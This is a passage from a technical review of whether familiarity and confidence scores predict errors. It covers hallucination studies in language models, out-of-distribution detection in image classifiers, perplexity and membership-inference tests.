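Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the subject, so these errors were bound to show strong attention to it, which explains part of this result. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the hidden states of either the subject's tokens or the prompt's last token. Both interventions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

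The reply helps, but the first of these tests isn't very independent. Information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt mainly through attention, so if blocking that path changes an answer, corrupting the information it carries will usually change the answer too. The rule may also favor confident errors. In the invented example, Chicago produced a large divergence partly because its probability started at 80%, while an answer that starts at 30% can't fall as far. If associated errors tend to have high probabilities for this reason, answer probability will do badly at detecting them.

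Still, the rule can't fully explain the failure. A signal that tracked truth would separate the 1,406 associated errors from correct answers regardless of how they were selected, and none of the five signals came close. The experiment also doesn't establish whether there are two distinct kinds of error. Dependence on the subject may vary continuously, with the average for correct answers as a convenient cutoff.

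### Planted correlations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar result without sorting errors by attention. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. They also linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise.

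Some detection methods worked well when ρ was 0. All of them, including a linear probe and several measures of the model's uncertainty, got worse as ρ rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

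The likely reason is that surnames carry no information when ρ is 0, so a model asked about an unfamiliar person spreads its probability over many answers. When ρ is 0.9, it can predict confidently from the surname alone, and the prediction will be right for at least 90% of people. It is just as confident about the exceptions, and gets them wrong. These people are unfamiliar, but their surnames are familiar enough to produce a confident answer. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model. To generalize well, such a model must learn the correlation, which makes it overconfident about the exceptions. Errors are easy to detect in a version that only memorizes its data, but that version is almost useless for new cases.

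Nobody controls the correlations in ordinary training data, so for existing models Wang and colleagues used a substitute. They took questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

If 100 articles mention the question's entities, 50 mention the answer's and 30 mention both, then *J* is 30/120, or 0.25. As *J* rose, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently, but this could be because more of those answers were right. The error-detection results are stronger evidence. For two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, every detection method became worse at finding errors as *J* rose, and most were barely better than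 chance on the fifth of questions with the highest *J*.

### Overshadowing

In the Chicago error, the link between Obama and Chicago outweighs the words "was born in". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study this kind of imbalance in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer". Such errors can arise even if every sentence in the training data is true.

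They define overshadowing with two sets of statements that share some of their words. Suppose the training data contain "Happy New Year" many times and "Happy Groundhog Day" rarely. Overshadowing occurs when the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The *relative hallucination rate* is

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

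If the model gives "Year" 90% of the time after "Happy New" and 45% of the time after "Happy Groundhog", *R* is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens and varied one factor at a time. When the common statements outnumbered the rare ones by a ratio *P*, between 2 and 100, the results followed

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where α and *P<sub>c</sub>* are constants. Going from 10 to 20 common statements for each rare one therefore raises *R* as much as going from 50 to 100. Since *R* can hardly exceed 1, the relation must level off eventually.

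*R* rose in the same way with the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one word in seven separates singers from politicians. *R* also rose with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. This is consistent with the finding that larger models answer more questions correctly, because *R* measures only how often one pattern displaces another. But it suggests that greater size won't necessarily remove this kind of error. In a case like the North Korean singer, the most familiar part of the prompt causes the mistake, so a signal that responds to that part would be high when the model is about to answer incorrectly.

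*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier way to predict these errors before the model answers. The method deletes one condition from the prompt and checks whether the output probabilities stay nearly the same. If they do, the condition probably had little influence on the answer. In the Obama example, this would mean deleting the words about birth and checking whether Chicago was still the most likely answer. Cheang and colleagues' test removes the subject instead, and can't distinguish a correct answer from one based on a false link. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar comparison to fix wrong answers as well as predict them. Their method strengthens the deleted words' effect on the output, and improved results by 13% to 28% on three benchmarks.

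Familiarity with a statement can also interfere with a model's judgment of whether it follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is true, but it doesn't follow from "George Bush resided in Texas". They paired conclusions with random premises, so the conclusions almost never followed. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were still about twice as likely to answer that a conclusion followed if they already classified it as true. Recognizing the conclusion seems to have influenced their answers about whether it followed.

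### High-certainty errors about known facts

The errors so far could all come from gaps in knowledge, with a false link or a common pattern filling the gap. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors about facts that a model demonstrably knows. An error had to pass three tests:

1. The model answers the original question correctly six times out of six, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness.
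2. It gives a wrong answer when the same question comes with a different introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that gave the fewest certain wrong answers and uncertain right answers combined. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A system that abstained only below the threshold would still give these wrong answers.

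Correct answers were still more certain on average, so certainty is informative, but chat training seems to make it less so. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors were above 0.9. Errors from Gemma 2 27B were about as certain as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

High-certainty errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues used two prompt introductions, one in the style of a child asking for help with a school project and another about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either introduction occurred under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

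In the second introduction, Alice is the smarter student, but Bob answers and needs only half marks to pass. Some of the errors may therefore come from the model imitating a mediocre student rather than failing to recall the answer. The child's request doesn't have this problem, and it also produced high-certainty errors. Simhi and colleagues chose both introductions to induce errors, so the 10% to 40% figure is not an estimate of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

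### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can also fail to recall a fact stored in its weights even when the fact had no unusual introduction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this is in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can give the answer after seeing the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after the text. They count it as *known* only if the model can answer four questions without that text. Two follow the fact's original direction (where did Oasis play first?) and two reverse it (who played first at the Boardwalk?). In each case, more than half of the gradable answers must be correct.

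By these definitions, GPT-5 (2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately. With *thinking*, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, the share fell to 11% or 12%. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Each fact takes only one step and needs little working out, so the reasoning seems to have helped the models find it.

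The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66% of the time. The text leading up to a fact can also help a model guess it. Even so, the large effect of thinking is hard to explain if the facts weren't stored.

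Popularity matters more for recall than for storage in these models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the 20% of Wikipedia pages with the most views and the 20% with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Familiarity could therefore help predict whether a model will recall a fact it has stored. But Gemini 3 Pro still couldn't directly recall about 15% of the encoded facts about the most popular subjects.

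Recognition was also easier than recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was easier than the original for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four. A model that can pick out the right name may still be unable to generate it, just as people can recognize an answer they couldn't produce.

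*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it can recall the fact it needs. In the paper's main test, models read a description that fit two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and had to choose between the names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose wrongly on 24% of 2,925 questions. For 61% of those errors, it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists. When the prompt included the scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2%.

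The same work tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Methods that used hidden states or uncertainty, without outside evidence, had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. On questions where the model knew the underlying facts, the best probe reached 0.73. A separate checker with access to both profiles reached 0.99.

### Popular subjects and popular answers

On average, models answer more accurately about popular subjects, but some recent tests suggest the opposite. The table compares three of these tests. Popularity refers to the subject in the first test and to the wrong answers in the other two.

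| Test | Model | Less popular | More popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Questions*: statements supported by sources | GPT-5.4 | 69% | 62% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 48% |
| Abdallah and colleagues: accuracy, random against popular wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 59% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 45% | 46% |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*: accuracy, by whether the wrong scientist is more famous | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 92% |
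| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 66% | 83% |

*Beyond Questions* had models list every fact they could recall about an entity. According to the prompt, a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and an obscure one only 5 or 10. This may have led GPT-5.4 to give finer details about popular entities, where it made more mistakes.

The scoring could also contribute, because a statement counted as correct only if a limited collection of documents supported it, and such a collection probably covers a smaller share of what people have written about a popular entity. But that would lower every model's score, and DeepSeek's rose while Llama 4 Scout's barely changed, from 46% to 43%. The relationship between popularity and accuracy in open-ended answers therefore seems to depend on how much each model asserts.

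The multiple-choice test by Abdallah and colleagues gives better evidence that models tend to choose popular answers, because it changes only the wrong options. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 70% to 64%, about as much as Claude's. When the right answer was the most popular option, Claude's accuracy rose to 67%.

Some of the paper's more striking figures follow from its design. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between being correct and choosing a popular option for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model. But when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any mistake is a popular choice, so even random guessing would produce a strongly negative correlation. The model's accuracy was almost the same with random wrong options (31.2%) as with popular ones (31.1%).

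In another version of the test, the right answer was "None of the above." Models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. The other two names, both obscure, must have received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. The bias against "None of the above" was therefore much larger than the bias toward the popular name.

In the test with two scientists, by contrast, errors were less frequent when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. This held in all eight combinations of model and reasoning level. Errors were also less frequent when at least one of the two was among the most famous 1%. The paper concludes that a general preference for famous names can't explain the errors, and attributes them to links between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. It didn't measure these links in the training data, so this explanation is a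 hypothesis.

The design of the questions may also explain why fame helped. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, so the model must have learned about that person. If a physicist is described as not having formulated special relativity, a model can eliminate Einstein more easily than someone obscure. Abdallah and colleagues similarly suggest that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 29% to 34% when the wrong options were popular because famous names that don't fit the question can be easier to rule out. A familiar wrong answer can therefore make a model more likely to choose it or help the model eliminate it, depending on whether the model has learned the deciding fact.

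## Distance from the training data and errors in classifiers

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of whether novelty predicts error. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, each test image has a correct label, and researchers can decide which classes to leave out of training. Researchers have devised many scores for detecting images unlike the training data, usually hoping that a system could avoid errors by rejecting those images. They now also apply some of these scores to text from language models.

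### Four novelty scores

A classifier turns an image *x* into a vector of features *z*, the hidden state just before its output. For each class *c* it computes a *logit*, ℓ<sub>c</sub> = *w<sub>c</sub>*·*z*, where *w<sub>c</sub>* is a vector of learned weights. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\ell_c)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j)}$$

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these, and it measures how clearly the classifier prefers one class to the others:

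$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c$$

The *energy score* measures the total strength of the evidence for the known classes:

$$s_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c \exp(\ell_c)$$

The energy score is the energy with its sign reversed, so a high score means low energy, which indicates a familiar input, as in a Hopfield network. When one class has a much larger logit than the others, the energy score is close to that *maximum logit*, which researchers also use as a score.

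Other scores use the features directly. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image is from the center of the nearest class:

$$d_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average feature vector of class *c*, and Σ is a matrix describing how the features vary together within classes. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for less in a feature that normally varies a lot. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance for the first feature and 1 for the second.

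The *nearest-neighbor distance* doesn't require each class to form a single cluster. It is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest feature vector in the training data:

$$d_{k}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Both distances are higher for new inputs, while the two logit scores are higher for familiar ones.

The logit scores can disagree, as these invented logits for three images show.

| Logits for cat, dog and truck | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
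|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 10.1 |
| 2, 0, −8 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10.7 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the first two images the same score, although the second has much weaker evidence for every class. The energy score separates these two, but it ranks the third image as the most familiar, even though the classifier can't distinguish a cat from a dog in that image and has at most an even chance of being right.

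### Four combinations of novelty and accuracy

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish the inputs that come from the training distribution from the inputs that a particular model classifies correctly. They call the latter the model's scope. The two sets overlap only partly, which gives four cases:

- **Familiar and right.** The image resembles the training data, and the model classifies it correctly.
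- **Familiar and wrong.** One of their examples is an ordinary, unaltered picture of a frog that the model misclassified.
- **New and right.** The model still recognized a cat after they had brightened the picture far beyond anything in the training data.
- **New and wrong.** This includes every image of a class that isn't on the model's list, since no available answer is correct.

A novelty detector should reject all novel inputs, including those the model classifies correctly, while an error detector should reject all misclassified inputs, including familiar ones. To see how much this difference matters, suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, with counts invented for illustration.

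| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| New | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All images | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector rejects exactly the 100 new images, so its AUROC for novelty is 1. Those images include only 40 of the 130 errors, or 31%, and the classifier labeled the other 60 correctly. The detector's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.62. Rejecting the new images lowers the error rate among the accepted answers from 13% to 10%.

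Guérin and colleagues ran the same test with real images. They used two types of network and three standard image sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The new images included images from unknown classes, altered test images, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. With unknown classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It did worse with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

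Even the figure for unknown classes may overstate the detector's performance, because it depends on how many new images the test includes. If the invented example had 900 images of unknown classes in place of the 100 new ones, the detector would catch 91% of the errors, but the error rate among the images it accepted would still be 10%.

The ranking of real detectors also depended on the task. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the features of each class's training images and rejects anything outside it. This method caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of new images. When the researchers left out training images that the model had misclassified, the boxes became tighter and the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

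Novelty doesn't explain every classifier error. Dietterich's (2021) lecture on detecting unfamiliar inputs, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, lists four threats to a classifier: ambiguous features, unreliable labels, too little training data nearby, and a class absent from training. Ambiguous features and unreliable labels can occur where training data are plentiful, so they can cause errors on inputs with low distance scores.

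### Unusual features and uncertain labels

The scores may also fail to detect novelty itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that feature scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, while logit scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which of its labels to assign. Neither is the same as whether the image comes from a different distribution.

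They demonstrated the problem with features by training a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then gave it pictures of dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, close to chance, although the network was bound to misclassify every dog.

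Classifiers tend to assign familiar labels with high confidence to new categories that closely resemble known ones. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

Larger networks learn more features, which helps them detect unfamiliar images, but the improvement is slow. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from new images using their features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the new images. For a difficult set of new classes, even the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data gave an AUROC below 0.95. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it using the same features.

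Most features are also irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one set of new images were often poor for another, so choosing them required knowing in advance what the new images would be.

Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes, contain more than one of the listed objects, so they could have several correct labels. Classifiers were uncertain about these photographs, and logit scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which weren't among their classes, as about familiar images.

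Even a perfect model of the training distribution wouldn't be enough to detect new inputs as well as possible. In another of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and new inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally likely under the familiar distribution, but 2 is far more likely to be new. Ranking inputs by their likelihood under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking higher numbers as newer gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the new inputs lie.

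Logit scores reflect uncertainty about the label, which is a poor measure of where an image came from. For predicting accuracy, though, that uncertainty may be more useful than the image's origin, because it bears directly on whether the label is right.

### Error prediction on ordinary images

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give the ideal rule for each task. To avoid errors, a system should accept an input if

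$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

where *c* is the cost of rejecting an input, relative to a cost of 1 for an error. If *c* is 0.2, the most probable class must have a probability of at least 80%. To avoid new inputs, the system should accept an input if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{in})}{p(x \mid \mathrm{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where the numerator and denominator are the input's likelihoods under the familiar and new distributions, and π is the share of inputs that are familiar. If π is 0.9, the system accepts anything less than nine times as likely under the new distribution as under the familiar one.

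The rules give the same result for some inputs between two classes, which may be both ambiguous and unusual. They give different results for an input far beyond one class, on the side facing away from the others. The classifier may label such an input with near certainty even though nothing in the training data resembled it. The rules also give different results for an ambiguous image in a region with plenty of training data, such as the third image in the table of logits.

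Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested how well methods designed to detect new inputs predict errors on ordinary test images from the known classes. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect classifications by ResNet110, one of their networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LogitNorm | 0.89 | 0.80 |
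| Maximum logit | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Energy score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ReAct | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ODIN | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Outlier exposure trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. LogitNorm normalizes the logits during training. ReAct limits the largest activations before computing a score. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and new inputs.

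None of the six methods beat the maximum softmax probability in any of the 36 comparisons, which covered three networks and two image sets. Some losses were tiny, such as outlier exposure's on CIFAR-10, but others were large. The energy score doesn't change the classifier's answers, so its lower AUROC comes entirely from ranking them worse. On CIFAR-100, it raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.089 to 0.129. In the same study, the methods did help with their intended task of detecting new inputs.

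The usual test for novelty detectors hides this drawback because it treats every image from a known class as one to accept, including those the model misclassifies. It therefore penalizes a score for being low on likely errors. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, showed that this can change which of two detectors performs better. They measured how many new images a detector accepts when its threshold admits 95% of the familiar ones. The maximum softmax probability did 28% worse than GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, when all images from known classes counted as familiar, but 17% better when only correctly classified images did.

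### The familiarity hypothesis

Logit scores often detect classes that the network was not trained on. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, they do this mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

Each logit is a weighted sum of features, and training gives positive weights to features that support the class. Suppose ten features normally add 1 each to the logit for cats. If an unfamiliar animal activates only six of them, the logit is 6 instead of 10. When this happens for every class, the maximum logit is low and the image counts as new. In a test with six known and four new classes from CIFAR-10, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of new classes.

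Proponents of the hypothesis looked for more direct evidence by blurring the main object in each image. Features that changed had to depend at least partly on the object. They then calculated how much each type of feature lowered the maximum logit for 857 images of new classes. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, the absence of features that normally support the predicted class accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of 7.5. Across all the images, the absence of such features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

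If a low score means that familiar features are missing, hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC for separating known and new classes from 0.67 to 0.54. Learning more features should also make the two easier to separate. A network trained on 80 additional classes from CIFAR-100 separated ten known classes from ten new ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 without the additional classes, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes.

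A false alarm about novelty may still warn usefully of an error. An obscured cat belongs to a known class, but the classifier is more likely to get it wrong, so rejecting the image may be sensible. A more serious weakness arises when a picture contains both a familiar object and a new one, because the familiar object should keep the maximum logit high and the new one would go unnoticed. The proponents predicted this failure but didn't test it. The failure resembles the overshadowing error about a singer in North Korea.

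### Combining novelty and confidence

Unfamiliar inputs still cause many errors. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, their model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and then 38%. A detector that rejected the brightest images would remove more wrong answers than right ones, but one that rejected the images from the first step would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

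A system can use separate scores for novelty and confidence. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

$$s_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\mathrm{OOD}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\mathrm{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\mathrm{ID}}$$

The first score measures whether the input is familiar. The second, the maximum softmax probability, measures whether the answer is likely to be right. The test images came from both known and new classes, and an accepted answer counted as an error if the image was misclassified or belonged to a new class. Coverage was the share of known-class images accepted. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the evaluation used the pair with the lowest error rate at each coverage level and measured the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve.

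The table shows this area for two networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B on ImageNet. "Near" classes look similar to the known ones and "far" classes look very different. The near and far tests use different images, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Scores used (lower is better) | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far | DeiT-B, near | DeiT-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
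| Energy alone | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Nearest neighbor alone | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Softmax and energy | 0.198 | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Softmax and nearest neighbor | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |

For ResNet-18, adding the nearest-neighbor distance to softmax lowered the area by 3% for near classes and 9% for far ones. For DeiT-B, adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered it by 6% and 21%. Novelty scores helped most with images that looked very different from the training data. The most helpful score depended on the network. The Mahalanobis distance was by far the worst single score for ResNet-18, but it was nearly as good as softmax for DeiT-B.

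Some of the improvement is automatic, because a system with two thresholds can ignore one of the scores. When researchers choose the best thresholds on the test images, adding a second score therefore can't make the result worse. For this reason, Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds on one mixture of images and applied them to another, with handwritten digits as the new class. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of known-class images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. On a scale of 0 to 100, softmax alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9, and the two together 26.0. The combination would have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images, so the thresholds from the first mixture transferred poorly to a different kind of novelty.

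Li, Sha and colleagues describe the gains for near classes as marginal, but the gains were larger in a stronger network. With DINOv3, a large image model fine-tuned on ImageNet, adding ReAct to softmax lowered the area by 13% for near classes (from 0.168 to 0.146) and by 18% for far classes.

Better training can help as much as adding a second score. The same researchers developed SURE+, a training method that alters and mixes the training images and favors solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. For ResNet-18 with softmax alone, SURE+ lowered the area from 0.202 to 0.173 for near classes and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far ones. Part of this gain came from making fewer errors, since accuracy on the known classes rose from 77% to 82%. Adding the nearest-neighbor distance then made no difference for near classes but lowered the area for far ones to 0.253.

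## Likelihood and distribution scores on generated text

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it chooses the next token from a large vocabulary, using logits and softmax as an image classifier does, so researchers can compute many of the same novelty scores for it. But those scores are harder to interpret, because developers rarely disclose a language model's training data, which may run to trillions of tokens, whereas anyone testing an image classifier can look up its training images. A language model's output is also a sequence, so researchers have to combine the scores of many tokens into one.

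In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) point out that researchers usually test novelty detectors by training a network on one dataset and treating another as new. This isn't practical with a large pretrained model, so there is no obvious set of "new" inputs to test against. The model may also answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. They counted a prompt as safe if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers were close to the reference answer. This label records accuracy, so a detector tested against it is an error detector even if its method comes from novelty detection.

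### Perplexity

The simplest score is *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text of *N* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Low perplexity can mean that a prompt is familiar or that the model is confident in its own answer.

Neither likelihood nor distribution scores guarantee that generated text is true. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, attribute hallucination partly to training, which teaches models to produce likely continuations whether or not they can be verified. One example is the false answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

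True text can also be unlikely, since probability depends on wording. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on the right answer but splits it evenly among three phrasings. Each phrasing gets 30%. A wrong answer to another question, with only one natural phrasing, might get 50% and look more reliable. (Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning.)

Averaging over tokens can also hide a low probability on the token that matters. If every token in a 20-token sentence giving someone's year of birth has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If the model instead gives the year a probability of only 0.1, the perplexity rises to just 1.24. A true sentence in a less predictable style, with a probability of 0.5 for every token, has a perplexity of 2. Ranking by perplexity would therefore rate the doubtful date as safer than the true sentence.

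Likelihood can fail even as a measure of novelty. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. It encoded the house numbers in an average of 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images in 3.46, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other types of model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than new house numbers.

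Part of their explanation is that the foreign images vary less. As a simpler case, suppose that each familiar input is a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical familiar input has a negative log-likelihood of about 2.05 bits per number. For an input whose numbers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the figure is 1.51 bits, because its values lie closer to the peak. That input therefore has a higher likelihood than a typical familiar input, although almost no familiar inputs look like it.

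### Membership tests

*Membership tests* use likelihood to answer the first of the four questions that "familiar" runs together, whether a text was in the training data. The most basic test uses perplexity alone. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a variant called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least likely tokens. They reasoned that unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely *K*% of tokens:

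$$\mathrm{MinK}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{i \in S_K}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *S<sub>K</sub>* is the set of those tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 have a perplexity of 5.3, and so do four tokens with 0.188 each. With *K* set to 25, the score is −4.6 for the first text and −1.7 for the second, so the first is more likely to count as unseen.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia pages from before 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, and pages about events from 2023 onwards. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

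However, the two sets of pages also differ in date. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that Min-K% separated two sets of Wikipedia text that were both absent from the training data, one of them written after 2023. Min-K% had therefore been detecting differences between periods, not whether the model had seen a particular page. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, evaluated membership tests on models trained on a public collection of text, and most tests barely beat guessing. Another method, which takes more compute, compares the model with reference models trained on similar data. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), its AUROC stayed below 0.7 for a model with 140 million parameters, even with 256 reference models.

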